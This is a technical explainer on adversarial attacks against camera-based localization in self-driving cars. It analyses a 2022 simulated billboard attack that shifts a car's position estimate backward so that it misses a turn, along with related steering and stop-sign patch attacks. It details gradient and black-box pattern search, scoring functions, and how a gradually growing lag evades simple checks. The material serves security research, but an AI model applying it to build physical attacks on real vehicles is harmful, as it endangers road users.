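# Adversarial attacks on camera-based localization in self-driving cars, and how they can cause a missed turn

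## How a car finds its position from a camera, and how an image can mislead a network

Localization means estimating a vehicle's pose, which is its position on a map and, usually, the direction it faces. A self-driving car can estimate its pose by passing images from an onboard camera to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters that engineers fit to examples. An adversarial attack on such a system places a computed pattern where the camera will see it, such as on a billboard, so that the network outputs a wrong pose. *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (Brand, Naeh and Teitelman, 2022) showed in simulation that such an error can make a car miss its turn. Other researchers have since attacked other methods of locating a camera.

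A route is a sequence of manoeuvres tied to places on a map. The software that follows it compares the car's estimated position with the map to decide when to slow down, change lanes and turn. An error across the road puts the car in the wrong part of its lane, while an error along the road, called the along-track error, changes the timing of the manoeuvres that follow. If the estimate lies behind the car's true position, which is called a backward shift, every instruction arrives late.

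Researchers disagree on how small these errors have to be. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford (2019) derived limits from lane widths, road curvature and vehicle dimensions. On local streets they allow an error of 0.29 m both sideways and along the road, and half a degree in orientation, with a failure probability of one in a hundred million per hour of driving. On freeways the along-road limit rises to 1.40 m. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls this kind of framework far too restrictive for real use because it relies on road geometry alone, and treats the along-road limit as typically much larger than the sideways one. Both works are about staying in a lane. Timing a turn requires less precision, so an attacker who wants to cause a missed turn probably needs an error of many metres.

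### Why cars use cameras for this at all

Under an open sky, GPS gives a position to within 1 to 5 m, according to Reid and colleagues. It is less accurate in cities because a receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal, and tall buildings interfere with the timing. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. If a building blocks the direct path, the receiver may lock on to a reflection, which has travelled further, so the measured distance is too long. If the direct signal and a reflection arrive together, they distort each other, and the measured distance can be too long or too short, with an error that changes quickly as the car moves. Satellite clocks and the atmosphere also cause errors, but those have established corrections. Errors from buildings have no general correction because they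 depend on the receiver's surroundings.

In *Real-time tightly coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization*, Cioacă, Irofti and colleagues (2026) found that satellite signals alone gave a valid position 42% of the time on one loop of a drive through Hong Kong and 39% on the next, with a typical horizontal error of 8 to 9 m. Much of the remaining time was lost because software rejected suspect measurements, not because the signal disappeared entirely. The researchers excluded one very dense stretch from the evaluation because satellite positioning produced almost nothing there.

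Cameras are cheap, most experimental vehicles already carry them, and the buildings that block satellite signals are good landmarks. *Look to Locate* (2025) describes a system that combines a single camera with other sensors and a 3D map, and reports average errors of about 0.98 m in position and 1.25° in orientation in indoor and outdoor driving tests. But few designers would rely on the camera alone. Reid and colleagues saw no single technology that met their limits in all conditions, and Ford's research car used sensor fusion, combining cameras with lidar, radar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

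### Five ways from an image to a position

The most direct method is a localization network, which takes one camera image and outputs a pose in an area it has been fitted to. Researchers also call this absolute pose regression, "regression" being the prediction of continuous numbers. It began with Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015), in *PoseNet*. Their network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs seven numbers: three for the position $\mathbf{x}$ and four for the orientation, in the form of a quaternion $\mathbf{q}$, a standard way of writing a rotation. To get training examples they filmed outdoor scenes in Cambridge with a phone and let reconstruction software recover the camera's pose in each frame. They then adjusted the network to make this quantity, the pose loss, small:

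$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_x + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_q, \qquad \mathcal{L}_x = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_q = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{q}} - \mathbf{q} \rVert$$

The position error $\mathcal{L}_x$ is the distance between the estimated position (with the hat) and the true one. The orientation error $\mathcal{L}_q$ is the same kind of distance between the two quaternions, whose length is one or very nearly one. Metres and rotations have no common unit, so the weight $\beta$ has to keep the two terms at about the same size; Kendall and colleagues searched for it by trial and arrived at values between 250 and 2,000 outdoors. Dropping one of the terms did not help, since networks that they trained on position alone or orientation alone did worse. Kendall and Cipolla (2017), in *Geometric loss functions for camera pose regression with deep learning*, got rid of the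 manual search by making the weights part of the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_x e^{-s_x} + s_x + \mathcal{L}_q e^{-s_q} + s_q$$

Training adjusts $s_x$ and $s_q$ along with the network's other parameters. Raising $s_x$ makes position errors count for less, but it also increases the $+\,s_x$ term, which keeps training from raising $s_x$ indefinitely.

PoseNet was accurate to about 2 m and 6° outdoors. It processes each image separately, so an error in one frame does not carry over to the next, although neighbouring frames look alike and will often produce similar errors. Chidlovskii and Sadek (2020), in *Adversarial Transfer of Pose Estimation Regression*, point out that a pose regression network that works on one scene fails on others. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, offered an explanation for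 the modest accuracy. They found that pose regression is closer to looking up similar training images and approximating from their poses than to working out a pose from the geometry of the scene.

In scene coordinate regression, a network predicts the 3D point in the scene that each pixel shows. A conventional geometric solver then computes the camera pose that would make those points land on those pixels. It computes candidate poses from many small samples of the predictions and favours the one that fits the most predictions. As before, errors do not carry over from one frame to the next, but the solver can now disregard a minority of bad predictions. This should make an attack harder for someone who controls only a small part of the image, at least where each prediction depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, although this is inferred from the design and not measured.

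This approach has the lower error in current tests. In *DAC-MACE*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their version on Cambridge Landmarks, the benchmark that grew out of the PoseNet recordings. Its median position error, averaged over five scenes, was 13.0 cm, compared with 267 cm for the 2017 version of PoseNet. Localization networks have improved since 2017. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) reduced the error to 56 cm on four of the scenes, but the best scene coordinate method they listed had an error of 12 cm.

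These results do not show centimetre accuracy across a city. The largest Cambridge scene covers about 8,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch, and Fan and colleagues leave tests at city scale and under changing light and seasons to later work. Scene coordinate regression has long struggled with large scenes. *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021) reported that it failed to converge on them, and newer designs handle larger scenes partly by dividing each scene among several small networks.

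Place recognition scales much better. It reduces the current image to a short list of numbers that summarizes its appearance, finds the stored image with the most similar list, and returns that image's recorded position. When the match is right, the error is roughly the distance to the nearest stored image. When two places look alike, the estimate can jump to the wrong one. Such jumps can raise the mean error far above the median, as Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) show in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*. On the driving dataset 4Seasons, a system that retrieved nine similar images and refined the pose with a 3D model had a median error of 0.14 m but a mean of 1.40 m. Nine frames in ten were within about 0.63 m, so the worst tenth must have averaged about 8 m or more. Adding a filter that tracked the car's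 recent positions cut the mean to 0.27 m but made the median slightly worse.

Visual odometry works without a map, by estimating the camera's motion from each image to the next and adding these steps into a path. An error in any step carries over into all later positions. A heading error of one degree puts the estimated path 1.7 m to the side after 100 m of straight driving, and underestimating each step by 2% leaves the estimate 10 m behind after 500 m. Practical systems therefore correct odometry now and then with a position from one of the map-based methods.

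Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) uses the same stream of images to build a map while tracking the camera's path through it. Error accumulates as it does in odometry, but when the camera returns to a place already on the map, the software can recognize the place and spread a correction over the path. If it mistakes one place for another, the false match distorts both the path and the map.

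How long an attack must last depends on which of these methods the car uses. To fool a localization network, an attacker must keep the pattern in view for about as long as the false position is meant to last. Disturbing odometry for a few seconds can leave an error that remains after the pattern is out of view. A single convincing wrong match may be enough to fool place recognition, unless the system checks matches over time.

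### Adversarial perturbations

Kendall and colleagues came across a harmless relative of these attacks. Motion blur thickens the outline of a building, which makes it look larger, and PoseNet then placed the camera closer to the building than it was. A simple change to the image had pushed the position in a predictable direction. An adversarial perturbation does this on purpose: it is a change to the input that someone has computed to make a network's output wrong. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the image, $y$ for the correct output and $J$ for a measure of error. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

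$$\max_{\delta} \; J\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Under this constraint, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a person sees nothing odd in the altered image.

Solving this is easier than it looks, because the machinery for training a network does most of the work. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters, which tells how to adjust each one to reduce the error. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and goes uphill. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in a single step, moving every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the error:

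$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent takes a smaller step $\alpha$, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back into the permitted range (the projection $\Pi$), and repeats:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

It is slower but usually finds stronger perturbations, because the gradient at the starting image only roughly predicts how the loss changes farther from that image.

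In an adversarial patch, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one visible area, such as a poster. Brand and colleagues credit a group led by Tom Brown with showing, in 2017, that a patch can ruin a network's prediction while covering a small part of the image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker optimizes to maximize the average error over many images or trajectories. It usually does less damage to any one image than a pattern made for that image alone, but the attacker does not need to know in advance exactly what the camera will see.

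Both gradient methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, an attacker without those parameters can try changes one after another and keep those that make the output worse, which takes many queries. They can also compute the pattern on a similar network of their own and hope that it also misleads the target network.

(The word "adversarial" has a second meaning in this literature. The papers by Li and colleagues and by Chidlovskii and Sadek both use it for a training technique that pits two networks against each other, and neither technique is an attack.)

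### What changes when the output is a position

Introductions to adversarial attacks mostly use classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the category as the attacker intended. A localization network instead estimates a pose, the camera's position and orientation, and this estimate has some error even without an attack, called the clean error. A perturbation changes the size or direction of that error, so the attacker has to decide which way to move the estimate and how far.

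Simply maximizing the pose loss would be a clumsy choice. The weight $\beta$ keeps the orientation term about as large as the position term, so part of the effort would go into turning the estimated heading. And the position term is a plain distance, which grows just as well when the estimate moves forward or sideways. For a late turn the relevant quantity is the along-track error with its sign,

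$$e_\parallel = (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is an arrow of length one in the direction of travel. A backward shift is a negative $e_\parallel$, and it matters only to the extent that it exceeds what the clean error would have produced anyway. Brand and colleagues considered two aims, a constant false position away from the route and a shift relative to the true position, and chose a backward shift. One plausible advantage is that a shifted estimate still advances as the car does, whereas a constant one would stand still while the wheels turn.

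The formulas so far describe changes to pixels inside the computer. An attacker with that much access to the camera feed probably has simpler ways to cause trouble. Changing the scene requires no access to the car, but the attacker has much less control over the pixels. The printer alters the colours, the light varies, other vehicles block the view, and a billboard fills only a few pixels from far away but a large part of the image up close. A single fixed pattern has to work under all these conditions, so a physical patch has to be universal at least over one approach to one junction.

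*DeepBillboard* (2018) is an early example of an attack on a network with a continuous output. The billboard was designed to shift a driving network's steering angle in frame after frame. The physical tests used recorded video, not an autonomous car. Because a wrong steering angle can't change the next image in a recording, the researchers also filmed as many abnormal drives as they could to approximate the view from a car already off course.

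## The 2022 billboard attack: the target system and the design of the pattern

Brand and colleagues used a billboard to make a simulated car miss a turn, as Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had done in 2019 in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*. The 2019 attack targeted a steering network, which turns a camera image directly into driving commands without estimating a position. Brand and colleagues instead attacked the position estimate, which changes what the pattern has to do to the network's output and for how long.

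### Billboards that attacked steering

Patel and colleagues worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. (An announcement from their engineering school, NYU Tandon, describes a billboard on the side of a highway, but the highway was a simulated one.) Their billboard was a screen with a built-in camera. The camera estimated the pose of the approaching car, and the screen showed an image designed for that pose. The attack was white-box, so they could find the images by using gradients to minimize this quantity:

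$$L(M) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\big|N\big(T(f_{p_i}(C_i, M))\big) - s_i\big|\Big] + R(M)$$

Here $M$ is the image on the billboard, $C_i$ is the view from the car at pose $p_i$, and $f_{p_i}$ pastes $M$ into that view at the right place and size. $T$ is a random change in position, sharpness or brightness, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over many of these changes. The network $N$ turns the altered view into a steering angle, which should be close to $s_i$, the angle the attacker wants at that pose. The last term, $R(M)$, penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels. The random changes were critical to the attack because a camera never records a billboard exactly as the attacker computed it.

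In one test, the attack was meant to make a car on a straight road swerve into the oncoming lane. A single image failed, but a changing sequence of images worked, and in heavy rain with other traffic the same sequence led to a head-on crash. In the other test, the car was turning right at a junction, and one still image on a billboard at the far side made it drive straight on, both in normal light and at dusk. One plausible reason a still image was enough is that the billboard stays near the middle of the car's view as the car heads towards it, so the image changes mainly in size.

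Kong, Guo and colleagues (*PhysGAN*, 2019) used printed signs instead of a screen. They trained a generator network to produce an altered sign from short videos of a drive past the original. During training, they pasted each candidate sign into every frame in the correct perspective and rewarded the generator for the steering errors the sign caused over the whole clip. A second network learned to tell the altered sign from the original, which pushed the generator towards signs that looked like ordinary advertisements.

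Kong and colleagues then printed the signs, filmed them from a car that started 70 feet (21 m) away, and ran the recordings through a steering network. With an altered Apple advertisement, the steering error was below 2° in the first three of 20 frames and above 11° in each of the last seven. An altered McDonald's sign produced the largest error, 19.17°, in the final frame. They attribute the increase to the sign filling more of the view as the car approaches. In a separate test, a person drove at 5 mph and turned the wheel according to the computed errors, and the car reached the curb after 10 seconds. This test only roughly approximates a car that steers itself, but it lets each wrong command change the next image.

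Steering errors are difficult to sustain. According to *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023), a single bad frame has little effect because the car limits how far the steering angle can change at once, and because the network processes dozens of images per second, so new outputs quickly replace a wrong one. Optimizing a pattern over many frames helps, but the attacker collects those frames along the car's normal path, and they resemble what the camera records less and less as the attack pushes the car off that path. *DeepManeuver* therefore runs the simulator inside the search and updates the pattern as the car moves. On average, this method forced the intended manoeuvres 20.7 percentage points more often than earlier techniques.

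More complete driving software can also correct a network's errors. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three driving programs from a public CARLA competition. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but patches designed to make it miss a right turn failed on two, TCP and NEAT, even though the networks in both programs planned a weaker turn. Both programs compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the directions differ too much. When Wong and colleagues disabled these rules, the steering attack succeeded on TCP but still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands.

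The rule that defeated these attacks relies on the car's position. In the CARLA programs, the position comes from GPS, which a billboard cannot alter. In a car that estimates its position from camera images, a pattern that shifts the estimate could also cause the rule to give the wrong result.

A position error also acts more slowly than a steering error. *DeepBillboard* measures danger by how far a wrong steering angle takes the car off its track. At 40 mph a car covers about 3.6 m in 0.2 seconds, so an error of 16.24° puts it a metre off course in that time. A wrong position estimate does not have this immediate effect if the car keeps to its lane by other means. To cause a missed turn, the attacker must keep the estimated position behind the car's true position until it is too late to turn.

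This takes more frames, but it avoids the problem that *DeepManeuver* addresses. Until the car misses the turn, it drives along the street as it normally would, so images collected there in advance are a good approximation of what the camera will record during the attack.

### The simulated city and its localization network

Brand and colleagues presented their work in 2022 as a proof of concept, using a target system they assembled themselves. They divided the car's software into a navigation module, which follows the route and announces the turns, and a driving module, which keeps the car in its lane and steers it through each turn. The localization network supplies positions to the navigation module. They left the driving module out of the study because the attack must take effect before that module starts preparing for the turn.

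The city is a commercial set of streets and buildings for Unreal Engine 4, software that renders 3D scenes for games. The area used measures about 1.4 by 1.1 km and has about ten streets, few junctions, and buildings that vary in shape, colour and height. The planned route follows one street from point A to junction B, where the car should turn right towards C. If it misses the turn, it continues straight towards D.

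A typical road in this city is about 50 m wide and has four lanes, so each lane is about 12.5 m wide, three or four times the width of a real one. Brand and colleagues gave the camera a 120° field of view because the roads are so wide. The width also makes the distances hard to transfer to a real street, because 30 m is between two and three lane widths in the simulation but eight or nine on an ordinary road.

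They rendered 100,000 images of this city, using 90% to train the network and 10% to test it. The simulated camera was between 0.4 and 1.0 m above the ground and pointed 7° upwards to bring more useful features into view. It always faced one of the four main directions, and never out of the city towards open land.

The network is convolutional, meaning it applies small learned filters across the whole image. It has about 1.06 million parameters, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and outputs three numbers: the coordinates $x$ and $y$ and the heading $\theta$. PoseNet outputs seven because it also estimates height and tilt, which matter little for a car on flat streets. Early versions of the network predicted heading much more accurately than position, so Brand and colleagues reweighted the position and heading terms of the loss, as Kendall and colleagues had done with their weight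 $\beta$.

The mean error on the test images was 30.4 m in position and 6.6° in heading, and the errors on the training images were almost as large, at 28.6 m and 6.2°. This suggests that the network was too small or too simple for the task, since a network that had memorized its examples would do much better on them than on new ones. A shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. Ten streets of this size have at most about 700,000 square metres of road, so if the training images were spread evenly, there would be at least one in each direction for every 31 square metres.

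Discussing a map of 3,500 test results, Brand and colleagues describe the mean position error of about 25 m as well within half the width of a street. Half the width of a 50 m street is 25 m, so this error is right at that limit, and the higher figure of 30.4 m exceeds it. The network is also inaccurate by current standards. On two driving loops in central Oxford, the single-image network in *NeuroLoc* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a mean error of 8.55 m and a median of 4.57 m.

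The heading error matters less for this attack than the position error. A low heading error is also less impressive than it sounds, because a network trained on only four main directions can do well by matching each image to one of them.

### What the network relied on

To find out which parts of an image determined the output, Brand and colleagues measured how much areas of 4 by 4 pixels contributed to changes in the loss. The most influential areas contained windows, columns, the outlines of buildings and the edges of sidewalks. Parts of the sky had some influence, but the network relied far more on the buildings and the street.

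The simulator draws the sky on the inside of a huge dome around the scene. Clouds can help the network estimate the car's heading, because a different part of the dome comes into view when the car turns. But the dome looks practically the same as the car drives forward, so the network has to estimate position from things at street level.

A billboard stands among those things and can display edges of its own, which may help explain why it can shift the position estimate while the rest of the scene stays the same. The influence maps are not a test of this explanation, because they describe ordinary street images. An area with little influence in an ordinary image could still have a large effect once it displays a pattern designed for it.

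### Choosing the direction of the error

Brand and colleagues considered two aims. The first was a constant false position, which would place the car at the same distant point, such as C, wherever it was on the street. The second was a relative shift, which could put the estimated position behind or ahead of the car. They chose a backward shift, so that the car would pass the last point where it could turn safely before its software began preparing for the turn.

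A forward shift would make the announcement come too early. The car might slow down and look for a junction it has not yet reached, but a driving module that can recognize the road ahead could wait for the real one. An early announcement therefore seems less likely to make the car miss the turn, though Brand and colleagues did not test this.

The constant position is probably also harder to achieve. The pattern would have to move the estimate by a different distance at every point on the street and outweigh everything else in the image, all of which indicates the true street. For a backward shift, the estimate only has to move towards places that look much like the current one. If pose regression resembles a lookup of similar training images, as Sattler and colleagues found, a small effect from the pattern might be enough to favour views from slightly further back on the same street.

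A sudden jump in the estimated position would also be easy to detect, because a car cannot travel several hundred metres between two images, and simple software could reject such an estimate. A backward shift can grow gradually as the billboard gets larger in the view. The car then seems to be moving more slowly than it is, an error that is much harder to notice.

### Searching for a pattern without gradients

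The pattern is a 16-by-16 grid of coloured squares on a sidewalk billboard before the junction. Each square has a red, a green and a blue value, so the search has to set 768 numbers, compared with more than 150,000 if it changed every pixel of the camera image.

The coarse grid does little to limit the attack, because the camera could not record much finer detail anyway. With 224 pixels spread across 120°, a board 10 m wide covers about 8 pixels at a distance of 80 m, assuming it is near the middle of the image and faces the car. At that distance, two neighbouring squares blend into one pixel. Each column of the grid would cover at least one pixel only within about 40 m.

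A gradient attack has to calculate how each colour on the billboard affects the rendered scene and, through it, the network's output. Some rendering software can supply the necessary derivatives, but the city was too large for Brand and colleagues to run such software on their hardware, so they used a black-box search instead. The program slightly changes the colours in a small area of the grid, tests the new pattern on images from several positions along the street, and keeps the change if the overall score improves. After several attempts without improvement, it accepts a worse pattern and continues from there, so that it can move away from a pattern that no small change can improve, even though a better one may exist elsewhere.

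"Black-box" here describes only the search method. The attackers had trained the network themselves and could run it as often as they liked on images from the target street, so the study does not show that someone could design such a pattern without access to the network.

At first they had Unreal Engine place every candidate pattern on the billboard and render all the images again, but this took too long. Instead, they rendered the street once with a black billboard and made a conversion table for each image that maps the squares of the grid to the billboard's pixels. Every image needs its own table because the billboard's size, position and shape change as the car approaches. The program can then colour the right pixels directly, which is much faster than rendering the scene.

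von Stein and colleagues discuss the same trade-off. Pasting a pattern into existing images is cheap and may be good enough for a flat billboard, but it works less well for objects with several faces, such as cars, and for changes in light or weather. They chose pasting for their own experiments too. The colours need care even on a flat surface. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, CARLA's daylight bleached the patches. A patch that they had optimized without allowing for this did not stop the car driven by TCP, while one that allowed for it stopped the car in all three trials.

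Gradients might have become practical once the tables were in place, because the derivatives of pasting are easy to compute. Patel and colleagues combined pasting with gradients, as did Kong and colleagues. Gradient attacks usually find stronger patterns than trial and error does, so the 2022 pattern is probably not the strongest possible for this network and billboard.

### Scoring a pattern over the whole street

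The search needs a single number that tells it whether one pattern is better than another. Brand and colleagues first used an L2 loss, which is built on squared distances. The result was a large improvement on a few images and almost none on the others. Such a pattern is of little use for delaying a turn, since the estimate would recover as soon as the car had moved on a few metres. They replaced the loss with a value function that they describe as fairness-based:

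$$V(\Delta) = \frac{1}{(n_B+n_F)^2}\left(n_B\sum_{j=1}^{n_B}\left|\Delta_j^B\right|^{\alpha} - n_F\sum_{j=1}^{n_F}\left|\Delta_j^F\right|^{\alpha}\right), \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The pattern moves the estimated position backward in $n_B$ of the images and forward in $n_F$ of them. The distance between the estimated and true positions is $\Delta_j^B$ for image $j$ in the backward group and $\Delta_j^F$ for image $j$ in the forward group. The sum of the backward distances raises the score $V$, and the sum of the forward distances lowers it. The search is for the pattern with the highest $V$.

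The exponent $\alpha$ reduces the weight of extreme values. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each distance counts as its square root. Increasing a shift from 0 to 10 m then adds about 3.16 to the sum, while increasing it from 90 to 100 m adds only about 0.51. With squared distances, the second increase would add 19 times as much as the first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same extra shift therefore adds more to the sum for an image that has hardly responded than for one that is already far off.

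The program also multiplies each sum by the number of images in its group, which rewards a pattern for moving many images in the right direction. Dividing by the square of the total number keeps the score comparable between sets of different sizes. The effect is easier to see in another form. If $b$ is the share of images that move backward, and $m_B$ and $m_F$ are the average values of $|\Delta|^{\alpha}$ in the two groups, the formula becomes

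$$V = b^2\,m_B - (1-b)^2\,m_F$$

so the share of images in each group counts twice over. If every image moves backward, $V$ is simply the average of $|\Delta|^{\alpha}$.

Suppose the set has ten images, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the network makes no errors without the pattern. A lopsided pattern pushes one estimate back by 100 m and the other nine forward by 1 m each. The backward group contributes $1 \times \sqrt{100} = 10$ and the forward group $9 \times 9\sqrt{1} = 81$, so the score is $(10-81)/100 = -0.71$. An even pattern that pushes all ten estimates back by 10 m scores $10 \times 10\sqrt{10}/100 \approx 3.16$. The table compares this scoring method with two simpler ones.

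| Scoring rule | One image back 100 m, nine forward 1 m | All ten images back 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared shifts, backward minus forward | 9,991 | 1,000 |
| Average of square roots, backward minus forward | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| Full value function | −0.71 | 3.16 |

With a sum of squares, the lopsided pattern would score ten times as high as the other, even though it helps the attacker in only one image. Taking square roots is enough to reverse the ranking. Including the group sizes lowers the lopsided pattern's score further, to below zero, so it ranks below a pattern with no effect.

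The example assumes that the clean error is zero, which avoids a problem with the definitions. Brand and colleagues place an image in the backward group if the pattern moved its estimate backward, but they define $\Delta$ as the estimate's distance from the true position. With a mean clean error of about 30 m, the direction of the shift and the value of $\Delta$ can conflict. Suppose an image's estimate lies 30 m ahead of the car without the pattern. If the pattern moves the estimate back by 20 m, it is still 10 m ahead, but the image counts as a backward shift of 10 m. Moving the estimate back another 10 m would help the attacker but reduce $\Delta$ to zero, lowering the score. $\Delta$ also includes any sideways error.

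The search did find a pattern that made the simulated car miss its turn, but the distance between the estimated and true positions includes the error that the network would have made without the pattern. Isolating the pattern's effect requires comparing the estimates with those from the same street and a billboard without the pattern. Brand and colleagues may, however, have computed the distances somewhat differently from the way they describe them.

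## How a lagging position estimate becomes a missed turn

Brand and colleagues compared their pattern with a black billboard, a white one and one with random colours. Judging the comparison requires knowing how large a backward shift must be to delay the turn too long, which depends on where the car is.

### The approach region

After the navigation module announces a turn, the driving module may have to slow the car, take images more often and process a wider part of the view before the car can turn. The car travels some distance during these preparations, so Brand and colleagues draw two lines across the street before junction B. The first, L1, marks the start of the approach region, where the navigation module should announce the turn. The second, L2, is closer to the junction and marks the last point from which the car can turn safely. The car turns if the announcement comes while it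 is between the two lines, and is supposed to drive straight on if the announcement comes later.

The position of L2 depends on the car's speed. A car that brakes fairly gently, at 3 m/s², from 50 to 18 km/h covers 28 m, so L2 has to be at least that far before the point where the car starts to steer into the turn. A slower car can start braking later, so its L2 is nearer the junction, which makes the approach region longer and the attack harder.

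The navigation module has only the estimated position to compare with L1. Let $s$ be the distance the car has driven past L1, $W$ the distance from L1 to L2, and $b(s)$ the backward shift when the car is at $s$. The estimate then lies $s - b(s)$ past L1, and the module announces the turn as soon as this number reaches zero. The car misses the turn only if

$$b(s) > s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } W$$

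When the car is at L1, any backward shift keeps the estimated position short of L1. Ten metres further on, the shift has to exceed 10 m, and at L2 it has to exceed the full width of the region. The attacker has to succeed at every point, because a single estimate beyond L1 triggers the announcement unless the module waits for several in a row.

The condition assumes that the module has not already announced the turn before the car reaches L1. With a clean error of tens of metres, an estimate could easily land too far ahead and trigger an early announcement. If the driving module then stayed ready for the turn, the billboard could no longer make the car miss it.

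An average over the whole street can therefore be misleading, as it was for attacks on stop signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested printed patterns meant to hide a stop sign from the network that detects it. The most effective pattern had an overall success rate of 71.2%, but when they fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, the car stopped at the sign in every run. The patterns failed at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph it needed about 15 m to brake, and the network still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 m away.

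### A worked example

Suppose the approach region is 20 m long and the car drives at 50 km/h, so it crosses the region in 1.44 seconds. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the simulation. The table compares a constant lag of 17 m with one that starts at 17 m and grows by 0.25 m for every metre driven. Negative numbers mean that the estimate has not yet reached L1.

| Car's true distance past L1 | Time since L1 | Estimate with a constant lag | Estimate with a growing lag |
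|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 s | −17 m | −17 m |
| 10 m | 0.72 s | −7 m | −9.5 m |
| 17 m | 1.22 s | 0 m | −4.25 m |
| 20 m (L2) | 1.44 s | +3 m | −2 m |

With the constant lag, the estimate reaches L1 when the car is 3 m short of L2. The announcement is very late, but the car can still turn safely because it has not yet reached L2. With the growing lag, which is 22 m by the time the car reaches L2, the announcement comes too late.

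A constant lag can also be enough if it is longer than the region. Otherwise the lag has to grow. In this example, the estimate has to advance by less than 17 m while the car covers 20 m, an apparent speed below 42.5 km/h. Comparing this with the wheel speed might expose the difference, though it is only a few metres over such a short stretch.

Real position estimates arrive in steps, not continuously as the example assumes. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 3 m in 0.22 seconds, and if no new estimate arrives in that time, the constant lag of 17 m also causes a missed turn. Brand and colleagues describe their position data as low-frequency. They show a view from 175 m before the junction, so if their 40 test images are spread evenly over at least that distance, the images are at least about 4.5 m apart. At a spacing of 4.5 m, an estimate would fall within the last 3 m only about two times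 in three.

### Why the lag can grow

A billboard takes up more of the image as the car approaches. For a simple camera and a flat board facing it, the width in the image follows from similar triangles, a relation that Wang and colleagues use for stop signs:

$$\frac{w}{f} = \frac{L}{D}$$

Here $w$ is the board's width in pixels, $L$ its real width, $D$ its distance from the camera, and $f$ the focal length in pixels. Halving the distance doubles the board's width in the image and quadruples its area. The board also grows faster in the image as the car approaches. Driving from 60 to 50 m away makes it 20% wider, while driving from 30 to 20 m away makes it 50% wider.

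If the pattern's influence on the network grows with its size in the image, the lag will grow too. Brand and colleagues report that the error was generally inversely proportional to the distance from the billboard. Under that rule, a lag of 17 m at a distance of 40 m would become 34 m at 20 m. Over the same stretch, the lag the attacker needs rises only from zero to 20 m, so the actual lag would exceed it throughout.

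Size alone does not guarantee this. In the stop-sign tests, the network missed one of the altered signs in about half of the frames at 25 to 30 m but in none between 5 and 15 m. The two attacks may differ because a stop-sign attack has to hide an object that becomes clearer as the car approaches, while a billboard only has to affect the position estimate more than the buildings around it do. Brand and colleagues' value function also favoured patterns that work at many distances.

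The growth ends at the latest when the billboard leaves the camera's view, because the network's next output then depends on the street alone.

### What smoothing does to the error

To reduce random errors in the network's predictions, Brand and colleagues fit a straight line to the current prediction and the seven before it. The navigation module uses the line's value at the current moment as the car's estimated position. A plain average of the eight predictions would suppress noise better, but it would lag three and a half frames behind because it would include positions the car has already left. The fitted line avoids this lag when the car moves steadily.

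The effect on an attack is easy to calculate if the predictions are equally spaced. Number them from $i = 0$ for the oldest to $i = 7$ for the newest. The average number is 3.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 42. In the standard formula for a fitted line, the weight of prediction $i$ in the line's value at the newest point is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{(7-3.5)(i-3.5)}{42} = \frac{i-2}{12}$$

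From oldest to newest, the weights are therefore −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 twelfths. The newest prediction counts most, and the two oldest have negative weights because an older position further back makes the line steeper. This kind of calculation is called a Savitzky-Golay filter, which *Confidence Intervals for the Savitzky-Golay Filter* (2024) derives as the best polynomial fit to noisy measurements. The weights are lopsided here because a moving car needs the estimate at the end of the window, whereas they would be symmetrical for an estimate at the middle.

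If the errors in the eight predictions are independent and equally large on average, the standard deviation of the smoothed error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \sqrt{\frac{60}{144}} \approx 0.65$$

times that of a single prediction. At best, then, smoothing would turn the network's mean error of about 30 m into one of about 20 m. The real reduction is probably smaller, since the errors in successive images are not independent.

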